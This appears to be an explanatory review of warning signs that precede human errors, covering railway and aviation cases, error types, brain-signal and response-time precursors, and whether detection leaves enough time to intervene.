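# Warning signs before human error and whether they leave time to intervene

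## What a warning sign before an error is

People often show a measurable change before they make an error. Their attention drifts, their responses speed up, their eyelids droop, or a finger starts toward the wrong button and stops. A precursor is a change that comes before an error and makes it more likely than usual. Researchers in cognitive psychology and in human factors (the study of how people work with machines and procedures) have looked for precursors in drivers, pilots, surgeons and laboratory volunteers, hoping that a timely prompt could prevent the error or at least the harm. Whether a prompt can do this depends on how well the precursor predicts an error and how much time remains once someone or something has detected it.

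The second of these was decisive in a railway accident in the south of France. On Saturday 3 August 1985, two trains collided head-on on a single-track line between Flaujac and Assier. *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020), a review of how the brain handles its own errors, opens with this case. The trains should have passed each other at Assier station, which had two tracks, but one train was late. The traffic controller nevertheless gave the waiting train its go signal at the scheduled time. He realised his error almost immediately but had no way to contact the driver, so he could not prevent the collision. Vidal and colleagues report 35 deaths; Nicolet (2008), in *Risks and major accidents*, reports 32.

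A French newspaper blamed "the awful error of one single man". Vidal and colleagues reasonably consider that short-sighted. The controller noticed his error quickly, as a safety engineer would want. He could have stopped the train if he'd had a radio link, but the railway didn't get one until later.

A radio alone is not enough, though. Aitken (2017), in *In case of emergency press button B or is it C*, describes a train that hit a truck lying on its side on a level crossing. The truck's driver had contacted the police, who contacted the train controller. The controller then had eight minutes and a working radio to warn the train's drivers. The controller made no broadcast call and instead called the trailing locomotive, but the drivers were in the leading one.

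### Slips, lapses and mistakes

"Error" covers several kinds of failure, which the psychologist James Reason sorted by how they relate to what the person intended. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) illustrates his scheme with making coffee. Someone who means to pour water into the machine but absent-mindedly pours milk has made a slip, because the action departed from a correct intention. Forgetting that the coffee is ready is a lapse, a failure of attention or memory that leaves something unnoticed or undone. Boiling the water before putting it in the coffee machine is a mistake, because the person does what they intended but the plan is wrong.

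The same types of error occur in cockpits, where the stakes are higher. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, analysed 245 incident reports from airline crews. One captain made a slip when entering 3,000 feet in the altitude alert window instead of the intended 8,000. Another had a lapse after being distracted by the first officer's actions, and climbed past 10,000 feet instead of levelling off there as intended. A third made a mistake while landing an aircraft that was new to him. He waited for the automatic callouts at 30 and 20 feet before raising the nose. He didn't know that the system skips them when the aircraft descends too quickly, and he landed very hard.

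Slips, mistakes and lapses are likely to look different to a sensor. In a slip, the action conflicts with the person's intention, and the nervous system can register that conflict very early, sometimes before the action is complete. In a mistake, as Blavier and colleagues explain, the action matches the intention, so the person can discover the problem only from the outcome, an obstacle in the environment or somebody else. A detector tuned to hesitation may therefore miss a pilot who is calmly following the wrong rule. In a lapse, there may be no action to measure. *Micro-Behavioral Accidental Click Detection System for Preventing Slip-Based Human Error*, a paper about catching unintended mouse clicks, describes lapses as hard to detect without several sensors on the user.

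Alexander's figures fit this picture fairly well. Inattention contributed to 89.1% of the lapses and 79.6% of the slips, compared with 39.4% of the mistakes. A perfect attention monitor would therefore have detected inattention in most of the lapses and slips, but in fewer than half of the mistakes. The percentages are rough because they come from voluntary reports that pilots wrote about their own errors afterwards.

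The evidence on which errors people catch for themselves is mixed. Alexander cites an experiment by Allwood in which sixteen people thought aloud while solving statistics problems. They caught 87% of their execution errors, which resemble slips, but only 52% of their errors of method, which resemble mistakes. In a later experiment by Rizzo and colleagues, people searched a database under two conditions. In one, they missed 5% of their slips and lapses and 32% of the mistakes that came from missing knowledge. In the other, they missed 16% and 18%. In the pil
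ot reports Alexander studied, air traffic control caught the majority of every type of error, with no significant difference between types. This does not necessarily contradict the experiments, because pilots rarely report a slip they corrected at once, so the reports mainly cover slips they missed.

Real errors do not always fit one category. In *French Trains Collide Head-on; 24 Killed* (1985), an early agency report from Flaujac carried by the Los Angeles Times, railway officials said the controller thought the late express had already passed. That would make his error a mistake, but if he had simply forgotten the delay, it would be a lapse. Either way, he gave the signal he meant to give, so a sensor on his hand would probably have detected nothing unusual.

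### Risk factors, precursors and errors already made

Discussions of warning signs often conflate three things that call for different responses. A standing risk factor, such as a night shift, raises the chance of error over hours or months. A precursor, such as closing eyelids, shows that an error is more likely during a particular period than during the periods around it. Detection comes after the error has been made, as it did for the controller at Flaujac.

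HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists distraction, time pressure, workload and noise among the conditions that make errors more or less likely. Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, writes that stressors such as fatigue, fear and heat are "neither necessary nor sufficient" to cause an error, although they clearly make one more likely.

A Danish study illustrates how little a risk factor can reveal about any one moment. *Permanent night work and risk of injuries* (Nabe-Nielsen, Aagaard and colleagues, 2026) linked the payroll records of 192,711 hospital employees to hospital-treated injuries. Staff who rotated through day, evening and night shifts had 37% more injuries than permanent night workers of the same age, sex and job type. That difference is large enough to matter when planning rosters, but the rates are still only roughly one injury in 2,600 days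 for rotating staff and one in 3,500 for permanent night staff. A daily alarm for rotating workers would therefore almost always be false. Night work is also a more complicated risk factor than it sounds. The researchers had expected permanent night workers to fare worse, but their injury rate was about the same as that of permanent day workers. Differences in tasks, and in who chooses to stay on nights, may explain part of this. The study counted injuries at home as well as at work, so it measures errors only indirectly.

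A precursor must vary from minute to minute along with the danger. The best-known candidate for drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time during which a person's eyes are more than 80% closed. Abe (2023), in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, ranks it among the most validated measures available. It rises after sleep loss and at night, in simulators and on real roads. But a precursor that works in one setting can be useless in another. Abe also lists cases where experimenters made people drowsy and PERCLOS did not change, including moderate drowsiness, older adults and aviation-related tasks.

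When an error takes time to cause harm, detecting it after it happens can be more useful than detecting a precursor. Reliable knowledge of an actual error is better than a vague sign that one may be coming, if there is still time to act. The controller's error was complete as soon as he gave the signal, but the collision came later.

### From the person's state to the effect

A warning prevents harm only if every step from the person's state to the final effect works. When a driver is tired, for example, drowsiness (the state) produces longer eyelid closures (the signal). A camera with software (the detector) turns the signal into an estimate of drowsiness, and an alarm sounds when the estimate crosses a threshold. The driver then has to respond, for example by stopping to rest, and the response has to prevent the car from leaving the road (the effect).

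Any link can fail while the others work. At Flaujac the response had no route to the train, and at the level crossing the call went to the wrong end of the route. HSE warns companies against assuming that an operator will always be present, notice a problem and act on it immediately. An alarm can also monitor the wrong link. One of Alexander's pilots, flying the final descent by hand, looked away to check a taxiway, and the altitude alert sounded as the aircraft sank below the set altitude. The alert depended on the aircraft's height, so it could not sound until the lapse had begun to affect that height. A sensor tracking the pilot's gaze might have reacted earlier, but it would also have reacted to many harmless glances.

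Even an unbroken chain takes time to run. The lead time is the interval between the moment when a precursor can first be detected and the moment when the error takes effect. A warning can succeed only if

**lead time > detection delay + decision time + action time**

Detection delay is the time the detector takes to raise the alarm. Decision time covers noticing the alarm, understanding it and choosing what to do. Action time runs until the correction has worked, and for a train it includes the braking. The intervention window is the lead time minus the detection delay, and the decision and the action both have to fit inside it.

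The detection delay is often built into the measure, which makes it easy to overlook. PERCLOS is an average over time, so it needs time to accumulate. *Driver drowsiness estimation using EEG signals with a dynamical encoder–decoder modeling framework* computes it over a one-minute window that advances in 30-second steps. Suppose an alarm used those settings with a threshold of one half, and an alert driver's eyes suddenly closed and stayed closed. The alarm would sound between 30 and 60 seconds later. By then, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour would have covered at least 800 metres. Such a detector may work well for drowsiness that builds over a quarter of an hour, but it is too slow for a single episode of sleep at the wheel.

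These times also vary from one occasion to the next. Even if the inequality holds for the average driver on an average day, it may fail when responses are slow, and a good share of slow responses are likely to come from drowsy people.

### How good a detector is, and how early

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of error-free moments that it wrongly flags. The base rate, which depends on the task rather than the detector, is how often errors occur among all the moments being watched. When errors are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its sensitivity is high and its false alarm rate is low. This matters because, as Reason points out, false alarms erode operators' trust in their warning systems.

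A detector that waits longer usually gathers more evidence and raises fewer false alarms, but it leaves less time to intervene. A sensitivity figure therefore means little unless the report also gives how long before the error the detector achieved it. The known signs fall into three rough groups by lead time.

| Lead time | Signs | What could still act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to minutes | Sleep loss, drowsiness that builds up, sustained stress or overload | A rest, a change of task, a second person |
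| Seconds | Drifting attention, eyes off the road, responses that get faster from one trial to the next | A prompt, or a pause in the task |
| Fractions of a second | A small muscle activation toward the wrong response | The person's own nervous system, or a machine that holds the action back |

The bands overlap, and one person can show signs from all of them within a few minutes. Vidal and colleagues report two of the faster signs from laboratory tasks in which people press buttons under time pressure. Correct responses just before an error tend to be quicker than correct responses before another correct one, a pattern known as pre-error speeding. Some correct responses also follow a partial error, in which the muscle of the wrong hand begins to contract but stops before the hand presses anything. It is much less certain whether signs this brief occur outside such simple tasks, and whether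 anyone could use them there.

The same timing condition applies to AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a series of actions with little or no approval at each step. An agent has no physical signs to monitor, such as eyelid movement or muscle activity, and it may complete a harmful action before a person has time to read the alarm.

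## Brain signals in the seconds before a lapse

A person's brain activity may change for some time before they miss a signal during a dull task, even if the miss looks sudden to an observer. In two well-known experiments from 2008 and 2009, the changes began 20 to 30 seconds before the error. That would leave ample time for a prompt if a machine could recognise the changes as they happened. Researchers have rarely tried to do this for single errors, and the results so far are modest.

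### How researchers record brain activity

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. Active regions draw more oxygen-rich blood, so the scanner can locate a change in activity to within a few millimetres. Its timing is much less precise because the blood response takes around five seconds to peak. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It follows changes within milliseconds but gives only a rough idea of where they arose. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the same electrical activity produces. It is as fast as EEG but usually requires a large machine in a shielded room. Of the three, only EEG is at all practical for someone driving a car or flying an aircraft.

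Most studies of lapses look for one of two patterns. The first is activity in the default mode network, a set of regions that includes the precuneus, towards the back of the brain, and the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front. The network is more active during rest than during demanding tasks, and researchers associate it with daydreaming, personal memories and other self-generated thoughts. The second is alpha waves, a rhythm of roughly 8 to 14 cycles per second in EEG and MEG recordings. Alpha waves tend to be strong when people relax with their eyes closed and weaker over brain areas busy with a task.

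Each pattern has led to an explanation of why attention lapses. *Neural markers of errors as endophenotypes in neuropsychiatric disorders*, a review of brain activity around errors, describes the default mode explanation: inward-directed thought gradually displaces attention to the task until the person makes an error, which brings their attention back. In the alpha explanation, a strong alpha rhythm marks brain areas that are idling or less ready to process input, so people should miss more when alpha is strong in areas the task needs. The two explanations are compatible and may describe the same drift, measured with different instruments.

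### Looking back from an error

The 30-second figure comes from Eichele, Debener and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction of human errors by maladaptive changes in event-related brain networks*. Participants did a flanker task in an fMRI scanner, pressing a left or right button to match the arrow in the middle of a row. The surrounding arrows appeared 80 milliseconds before the middle one and pointed the opposite way in half of the trials, which made people more likely to press with the wrong hand. The team had already used these recordings to study how the brain responds to errors, and reanalyzed them to see what brain activity preceded errors.

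The team first grouped brain regions whose activity rose and fell together. The blood response to one trial is still fading when the next begins, so they then separated the overlapping responses to estimate each one. Finally, they examined how these responses changed over the trials before an error.

The precuneus normally quietens when a trial demands attention, but before errors it quietened less and less. Over the same period, activity declined in frontal regions that help people to sustain effort. In *Prediction of human errors by maladaptive changes in brain networks*, a conference summary from the same year, Eichele and colleagues put the start of these changes at up to 30 seconds before the error. The signs were clearer about 6 seconds before it. Both changes reset once the person noticed the error or saw a message telling them to respond faster.

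Eichele and colleagues call the changes "maladaptive" because they suspect that the brain gradually reduces its effort while a task is going well. *Mal-adaptation of event-related EEG responses preceding performance errors* (2010) reports a larger EEG experiment, with 70 students, that supports this but also shows that some of the warning comes from the task. About a third of a second after the arrows appear, the EEG normally dips, reflecting conflict between the two possible responses. This dip became shallower over the five trials before an error, while responses sped up by about 2.5 milliseconds per trial. Trials came a little over a second apart, so the change built up over six or seven seconds.

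The students made 82% of their errors on trials where the arrows conflicted. Just before an error, though, 63% of trials were easy, compared with the usual 50%. A typical error came on a hard trial after a run of easy ones. The researchers removed the average effects of trial type before they measured the dip, so the sequence probably does not explain the whole change in the EEG. Still, anyone who knew the order of the trials could have predicted some of the extra risk without EEG.

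*Prestimulus alpha and mu activity predicts failure to inhibit motor responses* (Mazaheri, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2009) reports a much briefer sign. The study used MEG during a go/no-go task, in which people press a button for one kind of stimulus and hold back for another. Just before a stimulus that people wrongly responded to, alpha was stronger at the back of the head, and mu, a similar rhythm, was stronger over the areas that control movement. This gives a lead time of about a second. Alpha fell again after an error, as would be expected if the error had brought the person's attention back to the task.

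Health Imaging's *Brain waves can predict mistakes* reports that the study had 14 participants and suggests that the discovery could lead to devices that alert air traffic controllers when their attention flags. In a laboratory, software could delay the next stimulus until the alpha activity subsided. A controller's device could not delay the aircraft, so it would need another way to gain a second.

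The best evidence for a longer lead time in EEG comes from *Uncovering the Neural Signature of Lapsing Attention* (O'Connell, Dockree and colleagues, 2009). Participants watched a patterned square that changed every 800 milliseconds. About one pattern in twelve lasted 1,120 milliseconds, and they had to press a key when they saw one. The difference is easy to notice for a short time, and everyone had to catch every long pattern in a practice session before starting. Over half an hour, however, the 21 people in the analysis caught only 64% of the roughly 200 long patterns each was shown. They almost never pressed the key for a normal pattern, so they weren't guessing.

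The square also flickered 25 times a second, and the brain's visual areas respond in step with such a flicker. O'Connell and colleagues used the size of that response as a continuous measure of basic visual processing. It averaged 1.857 microvolts before targets that people caught and 1.858 before targets they missed, so by this measure people processed the square equally well in both cases.

Other signals did differ between hits and misses. Alpha rose from about 20 seconds before a miss but stayed level before a hit. In the last three to four seconds, the P3, a response at the front of the head, was weaker before misses. O'Connell and colleagues think it reflects how people keep track of the rhythm of the task. During the target itself, people about to miss it also showed less of the slow electrical build-up that normally accompanies expecting an event. The team suggest that control over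 attention decays gradually and that performance suffers only once the decay passes some threshold.

The 20-second figure is less certain than the others. O'Connell and colleagues compared hits with misses in 19 overlapping time windows to find when the alpha difference began. They accepted a one-in-ten chance of a false positive in each window, instead of the usual one in twenty, because they considered this step exploratory. Targets also came about nine seconds apart, so the 20 seconds before a miss usually included one or two earlier targets, and some of the early alpha may reflect earlier lapses. The difference was also present in the last four seconds, which contained no other targets, so it seems more certain that the effect exists than that it starts 20 seconds before a miss.

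### Why an average is not a forecast

In all these experiments, researchers sort the trials afterwards and compare the average recording before misses with the average before hits. O'Connell and colleagues had around 45 usable recordings of each kind per person for part of this analysis. They discarded any trial with a blink or other large disturbance in the four seconds before the target, and excluded seven volunteers who had too few hits or misses to average. A monitor in a lorry would have to predict an error from one recording at a time, taken from a driver who blinks.

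A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that alpha varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and that before misses the whole curve sits half a standard deviation higher than before hits. With 45 trials of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

**√(1/45 + 1/45) ≈ 0.21 standard deviations**

The difference of 0.5 is more than twice that, so a researcher would probably detect it. Now take a single trial, with hits and misses equally likely. The best available rule is to forecast a miss whenever alpha is above the midpoint between the two averages. The share of trials that this rule sorts correctly is

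**Φ(d / 2) = Φ(0.25) ≈ 60%**

where d is the difference in standard deviations and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Tossing a coin would get 50%. An alpha difference can therefore be perfectly real, and visible in person after person, while being nearly useless as an alarm.

### Forecasting a single miss

In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021) used MEG to record the brain activity of 21 students as they watched dots move along marked paths towards an object in the centre of a screen. Each dot normally turned away at a set point, about 1.2 seconds after it appeared. Sometimes a dot failed to turn, and if it was the target colour, the student had about 0.4 seconds to press a button before it hit the object.

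In some blocks, half of the relevant dots failed to turn. In others, only 2 out of 32 failed, which is closer to monitoring a reliable system. Students got better at spotting these targets when they were common and worse when they were rare. In the last block with rare targets, students missed 76% of them, although that figure is imprecise because each person saw only two targets per block.

The researchers first trained software to estimate from the MEG signal how far a dot was from the centre, using only trials that the student had handled correctly. They then ran it on other trials and kept a running count of how often it got the distance right. If the student's brain activity contained little information about the dot's position, the software would often be wrong, and a score below a cut-off led to a forecast that the student would miss. The researchers set each student's cut-off from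 the other students' data. Training on correct trials alone makes sense for practical use, because a railway control room produces thousands of correct decisions for every failure.

The 2021 paper reported 85% accuracy late in the dot's approach, and about 80% at 800 milliseconds before the student had to respond. In 2023 Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues published a correction that lowered both figures considerably.

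| Measure (chance is 50%) | 2021 paper | 2023 correction |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast accuracy 80 ms after the dot appeared | 68% | 59% |
| Forecast accuracy 800 ms before the required response | about 80% | about 64% |
| Forecast accuracy late in the approach | 85% | 65.4% |
| Accuracy in reading the dot's distance, correct trials | about 80% | about 60% |
| Accuracy in reading the dot's distance, missed trials | about 55% | about 56% |

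The problem was a leak between training and test data. The researchers divided the recordings into ten parts, trained the software on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. This standard procedure gives a fair result only if the test data are new to the software. But at each distance, a single trial supplied four or five samples from a period of about 80 milliseconds, and the original analysis assigned these samples at random to the ten parts, so samples from the same trial could end up in both the training and test data.

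Brain signals change little between moments so close together. Nearly every test sample from a correct trial therefore had a close copy in the training data, labeled with the right answer. The software could score well by matching these copies, without learning anything that would help it with a new trial. To correct this, the researchers kept all samples from each trial together, in either the training data or the test data.

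The leak was especially damaging because it raised the software's score only on correct trials, from about 60% to about 80%. The software never trained on missed trials, so the training data contained no copies of them and its score on them was not inflated. The forecast depended on the gap between the two scores, and most of that gap came from the leak. In the corrected data, the gap is about four percentage points.

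In the corrected analysis, misses could still be forecast at better than chance, but some of the original paper's other findings were not supported. For example, the original paper reported weaker coordination between frontal and visual areas before misses, but the corrected analysis gives moderate evidence of no difference.

The lower accuracy is also more believable. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues list three earlier attempts to forecast errors from brain activity, with best accuracies of 62%, 63% and 72% against chance levels of 50%, 55% and 59%. Those methods therefore beat chance by 8 to 13 percentage points. The new method would have far outperformed them at 85%, but its 65.4% is about 15 points above chance, only slightly better than the earlier gains. On the bell-curve calculation above, 65.4% corresponds to a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally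 call large.

If the wrong forecasts fell evenly on both kinds of trial, the method would catch about two-thirds of misses and wrongly flag about a third of the trials that the student would have handled correctly. It would also give little indication of which error was coming, since the same weak signal appeared when students pressed the button at the wrong moment or for the wrong dot. A warning 800 milliseconds ahead leaves a person little time to spare, because people in O'Connell's experiment took 626 milliseconds on average to respond to a target they had noticed. Software could use the warning to stop the dot, though.

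The corrected results do agree with O'Connell's on one point. Before a miss, the brain signal was noisier but still contained about as much information on which side a dot had come from. Information about the dot's distance from the centre weakened, and students needed this to judge whether the dot had failed to turn. In both experiments, people about to miss a target seem to have kept seeing the display but lost track of the part that mattered.

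MEG is impractical in a control room, so the next step was to try the method with EEG. *Using EEG to detect lapses in sustained attention to moving stimuli* (Lowe, Woolgar and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 25 people doing the same moving-dot task. As in the 2021 study, the software was worse at reading the dot's progress before a miss than before a hit, and the researchers used this drop to forecast misses on single trials. They describe the results as a foundation for sensitive and specific detectors, but such a detector is still some way off. Two of the four researchers, Woolgar and Rich, also worked on the 2021 study, so an independent team has yet to confirm the method.

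Another recent EEG study tackled an easier problem than predicting errors, which was recognising a person's state of attention. In *Decoding Distraction From the Human Brain*, a 2025 preprint, twenty adults each completed 3,200 trials of a go/no-go task. At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's 2026 meeting, the researchers reported that software could use the EEG to classify a person as "in the zone" or "out of the zone" with about 80% accuracy. They defined these states by how much the person's response times varied, and the result held after they accounted for response speed. But people give plenty of correct responses while out of the zone, so recognising the state 80% of the time does not mean forecasting 80% of errors. It might still be enough to suggest a break.

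### How well the signs hold up elsewhere

The rise in alpha has appeared in several other tasks. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (2026), a review of head-worn sensors for pilots, describes an experiment in which people watched a clock-like display for rare irregularities. Alpha rose about 10 seconds before they missed one, and the P3 weakened as it had in O'Connell's experiment. In another study, alpha before the stimulus predicted errors when people matched words and colours. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but the lead time ranges from about 20 seconds to about one, depending on the task and on how far back the researchers looked. A lead time from one of these tasks may therefore not apply to driving.

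Snipes and Meier (2024), in *Extended wakefulness alters the relationship between EEG oscillations and performance*, tested people when they were rested and again after 20 hours awake, and found that the link between brain rhythms and performance differed between the two conditions. An alarm tuned on rested volunteers might therefore work less well for exhausted drivers, who need it most.

Evidence for the default mode account is much more mixed. *Ongoing Activity in Temporally Coherent Networks Predicts Intra-Subject Fluctuation of Response Time* (2014) found that slow responses were associated with activity in the network just after a trial began, but not before it. *Default Network Activity Is Associated with Better Performance in a Vigilance Task* (Bogler, Vowinkel and colleagues, 2017) reported almost the opposite of what the account predicts. Studies have not always replicated the decline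 in frontal activity either. *Neural Activity Changes Associated with Impulsive Responding* (2013) found no significant drop before errors in the regions tested. The researchers suggest that the flanker task produces more conflict between responses than their task did, and so depends more on those frontal regions.

Kamp, Sorger and colleagues (2018), in *The prestimulus default mode network state predicts cognitive task performance levels*, scanned participants with fMRI while they judged whether two three-dimensional shapes were the same object after rotation or mirror images. Trials came without warning, 30 to 40 seconds apart, which left plenty of time for minds to wander and should have favoured the default mode account. But activity in the default mode network just before a trial did not differ between correct and incorrect answers.

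That comparison included only 11 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Two other measures from the same experiment did show differences. The network was less active before fast correct answers than before slow ones, a result that Kamp and colleagues originally reversed in their abstract and later corrected. Activity in the network's two main hubs was also more closely linked before incorrect answers. With several measures to choose from and so few participants, it's hard to know how reliable these positive results are. Kamp and colleagues specify that by "predictive" they mean a correlation.

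Part of the disagreement may come from assuming that more activity in the network is always worse. Kamp and colleagues describe an earlier study by Esterman and others in which fairly high activity went with a steady state and few errors, and errors became more likely only when activity rose beyond a moderate level. If that is right, a single threshold for everyone would not work, because a detector would first have to establish what level is moderate for each person.

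Kamp's null result also has a simpler explanation. The researchers had adjusted the difficulty of the rotations so that each person would get roughly 70% right, which guaranteed errors to study. Many of those errors probably happened because the rotation was hard rather than because attention lapsed, so there is no particular reason to expect signs of mind wandering before them.

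## Response speed and hesitation before mistakes

In repetitive tasks, people usually respond faster just before an error, a pattern called pre-error speeding. People also hesitate before some errors, mainly when they are unsure what to do. Both signs are much easier to record than brain activity, because any task that people do on a keyboard or touchscreen already produces response times.

### Speeding up in repetitive tasks

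Much of the evidence comes from the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART) and its variants, which Shelat, Schooler and Giesbrecht (2024) review in *Predicting attentional lapses using response time speed in continuous performance tasks*. People watch a rapid stream of stimuli, such as digits, and press a key for each one except a rare target, such as 3. After many presses in a row, pressing becomes a habit, and people often press for the target too. Because they respond on almost every trial, researchers can track their speed up to the error, which is much harder in tests that require a response only to rare targets.

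People can respond substantially faster before a mistake than before a correct response. In experiments that deBettencourt and colleagues published in 2019, people pressed one key for circles, which made up 90% of the displays, and another for squares. Over the three trials before a square, responses averaged 309 milliseconds when people then pressed the wrong key and 363 milliseconds when they pressed the right one. In a second group, the averages were 304 and 378 milliseconds. A new display appeared every 800 milliseconds, so the three trials lasted about 2.4 seconds.

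People also speed up before errors outside the laboratory. *Can mind-wandering be timeless?* (Jackson, Weinstein and Balota, 2013) found this over the four trials before an error when younger and older adults did the SART online. *The time course of an error* (Malykke, Siqi-Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the largest data set, from 17,784 players of the mobile game Airport Scanner, who swiped items up or down into bins. Players began to speed up as early as 12 trials before an error and stayed slower than usual for up to 15 trials after it. Even a tiny average change would be detectable in a sample this large, so the result is better evidence of when speeding starts than of how useful it would be as an alarm.

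*Neural Activity Changes Associated with Impulsive Responding* gives a better measure of how useful response speed is as a warning sign. Twenty-two people had to press a button for every Japanese traffic sign they saw except the one warning of a traffic light ahead. They wrongly pressed for that sign 39% of the time. A person's average speed during the preceding run of signs predicted these errors with an "area under the curve" of 0.76. This means that if you picked one run that ended in an error and one that ended correctly, the run with the error would be faster about 76% of the time.

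Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for alpha waves, this corresponds to a difference of about one standard deviation. If errors and correct responses were equally common, the best single cut-off would sort about 69% of runs correctly, compared with 65.4% for the corrected MEG forecasts in the moving-dot task. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but response timing seems to predict errors roughly as well as MEG does.

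### Speed and the wandering mind

The evidence that speeding is a sign of mind-wandering is weak. The idea gained support from a 2008 experiment by Smallwood and colleagues, which Shelat and colleagues describe. Its 22 participants did the SART and reported from time to time what they were thinking about. They sped up before errors and also before "zoning out", meaning mind-wandering they had not noticed until the experimenters asked.

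McVay and Kane tested the idea again in 2012 with data from 386 people. Unlike Smallwood's team, they compared each response with that person's own average. Without this step, differences between habitually fast and slow people can look like changes within one person.

People were more likely to press by mistake after a run of responses that was fast by their own standards or that sped up as the target approached. Speeding up did not reliably come before reports of mind-wandering, although unusually slow runs tended to come before reports of being on task.

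Differences between the two studies might explain the disagreement. Shelat and colleagues point out that McVay and Kane did not ask whether people had been aware of their minds wandering, while Smallwood's link was specifically with mind wandering that people had not noticed. Half of Smallwood's trials also came from a version of the task that ran at half the speed. But when Polychroni and colleagues later asked about awareness too, response patterns still did not predict whether people's thoughts were on the task.

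In *Phenomenology of future-oriented mind-wandering episodes*, people doing the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART) made errors on about 38% of targets when they reported mind-wandering and 32% when they did not, yet they responded slightly more slowly when mind-wandering (353 milliseconds against 346). In *Single‐Unit Activity in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe Reflects Reduced Error Monitoring* (2026), hospital patients did a similar task. Their wrong presses were faster than their correct ones, averaging 378 milliseconds against 503, but their correct presses took about the same time whether or not their minds were wandering.

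Speeding probably reflects how ready a person is to press, whatever they are thinking about. The researchers who used traffic signs describe a kind of brake that people apply when they expect that they may have to stop. The brake slows responses, and when it slackens, the habitual press comes faster and is harder to withhold. It can slacken because attention has lapsed or because someone has decided to go quickly and accept a few errors.

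Slow responses can also be a sign of lapses. According to *Investigating the role of attentional effort in the efficacy of goal-setting*, the psychologist Bills noticed long ago that people doing monotonous mental work occasionally take more than twice their usual time to respond. He called these pauses "blocks" and thought of them as tiny rest breaks. Bertelson and Joffe later found that response times and errors rose before a block and performance improved afterward. An alarm triggered only by faster responses would miss this kind of lapse.

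### Hesitation when a person is unsure

The belief that people hesitate before mistakes holds up better when the difficulty is knowing the right answer. People are generally less confident in decisions that took them longer. In mouse-tracking studies, when people choose between two closely competing options, the cursor tends to bend towards the one they eventually reject. But long decision times and bent cursor paths are signs that a decision is hard, and people get many hard decisions right.

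In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) collected 14,841 typing errors from people who had 1.8 seconds to type each seven- or eight-letter word they heard. They chose fairly uncommon words to make the task harder. People took 392 milliseconds on average to press the first key of a word they went on to mistype, compared with 318 milliseconds for a word they typed correctly. Pinet and Nozari note that speakers are also slower to start words they get wrong.

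The typists took about 165 milliseconds per key, so a slow first keystroke could precede a wrong seventh letter by about a second. That is long enough for software to highlight the word, but the typist would probably finish typing it before reacting.

The results differ in continuous typing. *Performance breakdown effects dissociate from error detection effects in typing* (Kalfaoğlu and Stafford, 2014) reviews earlier work in which skilled typists and pianists slowed down before an error, pianists up to three keys ahead. Kalfaoğlu and Stafford then asked 19 people to type 100 sentences without seeing their hands or what they had typed. Keystrokes before an error were no slower or faster on average than those before a correct key, but their timing was more irregular, and the wrong keystroke itself was slow.

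Slowing in skilled actions has at least three possible explanations. The brain may compare a planned movement with the intended one, notice the mismatch early and start to hold the movement back. The performance may also already be breaking down, so that rhythm is lost before the error rather than in response to it. A slow wrong keystroke could also result from a late, failed attempt to cancel it. Kalfaoğlu and Stafford favour breakdown as the explanation for irregular timing before the error, and early detection as the explanation for the slow keystroke. If they are right, only the irregular timing is a precursor, because the slow keystroke is part of an error already under way.

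### Why slips are fast and doubtful answers slow

Evidence-accumulation models can account for both patterns. They treat a decision as a running tally of noisy evidence for one response over another, and the person acts once the tally reaches a threshold. Two quantities matter most. One is the threshold *a*, which is how much evidence the person requires. The other is *v*, the average evidence gained per second for the correct response. In the simplest version, with both quantities scaled to the amount of noise,

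**error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2av))**

**average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)**

where tanh is a function that levels off at 1 for large positive values and at −1 for large negative ones. The decision time leaves out the time needed to see the stimulus and move the hand. Some invented values show how the model behaves.

| Situation | a | v | Error rate | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
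| Clear evidence, normal caution | 1 | 1.5 | 5% | 0.60 s |
| Clear evidence, little caution | 0.5 | 1.5 | 18% | 0.21 s |
| Weak evidence, normal caution | 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.92 s |
| Strong evidence for the wrong answer | 1 | −1.5 | 95% | 0.60 s |

Within each row of this simple model, errors take as long on average as correct responses. Speed and error become linked when a person moves from one row to another. If someone's caution varies while the evidence stays clear, most of their errors fall in the careless periods, when they respond quickly. The SART is similar, because its stimuli are easy to tell apart and habit makes people press on less evidence. If caution stays constant but some questions are harder than others, most errors fall on the hard questions, which people answer slowly. Typing uncommon words from dictation is closer to this case.

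The last row represents a mistake made with full confidence. The person's knowledge or assumptions give them strong evidence for the wrong answer, so they reach it just as quickly as they would a right one. The captain in Alexander's reports who waited for callouts that never came is a plausible real example, since he had no reason to doubt that he would hear them.

### Triggering a test in real time

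Most of the studies above looked for patterns after the session was over. An alarm has to find them while the person is still working, in what engineers call a closed loop: a measured signal triggers a prompt or a change in the task straight away. deBettencourt and colleagues devised a simple rule for this in their task with circles and squares. They used it to decide when to test people's memory:

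1. Record each response time, and keep a running mean and standard deviation of all the person's responses so far. The first 80 trials of a block serve only to get these estimates started.
2. Set a fast line one standard deviation below the running mean, and a slow line one standard deviation above it.
3. After each response, take the mean of the last three.
4. If that mean falls below the fast line or rises above the slow line, trigger a memory test. Otherwise, carry on.

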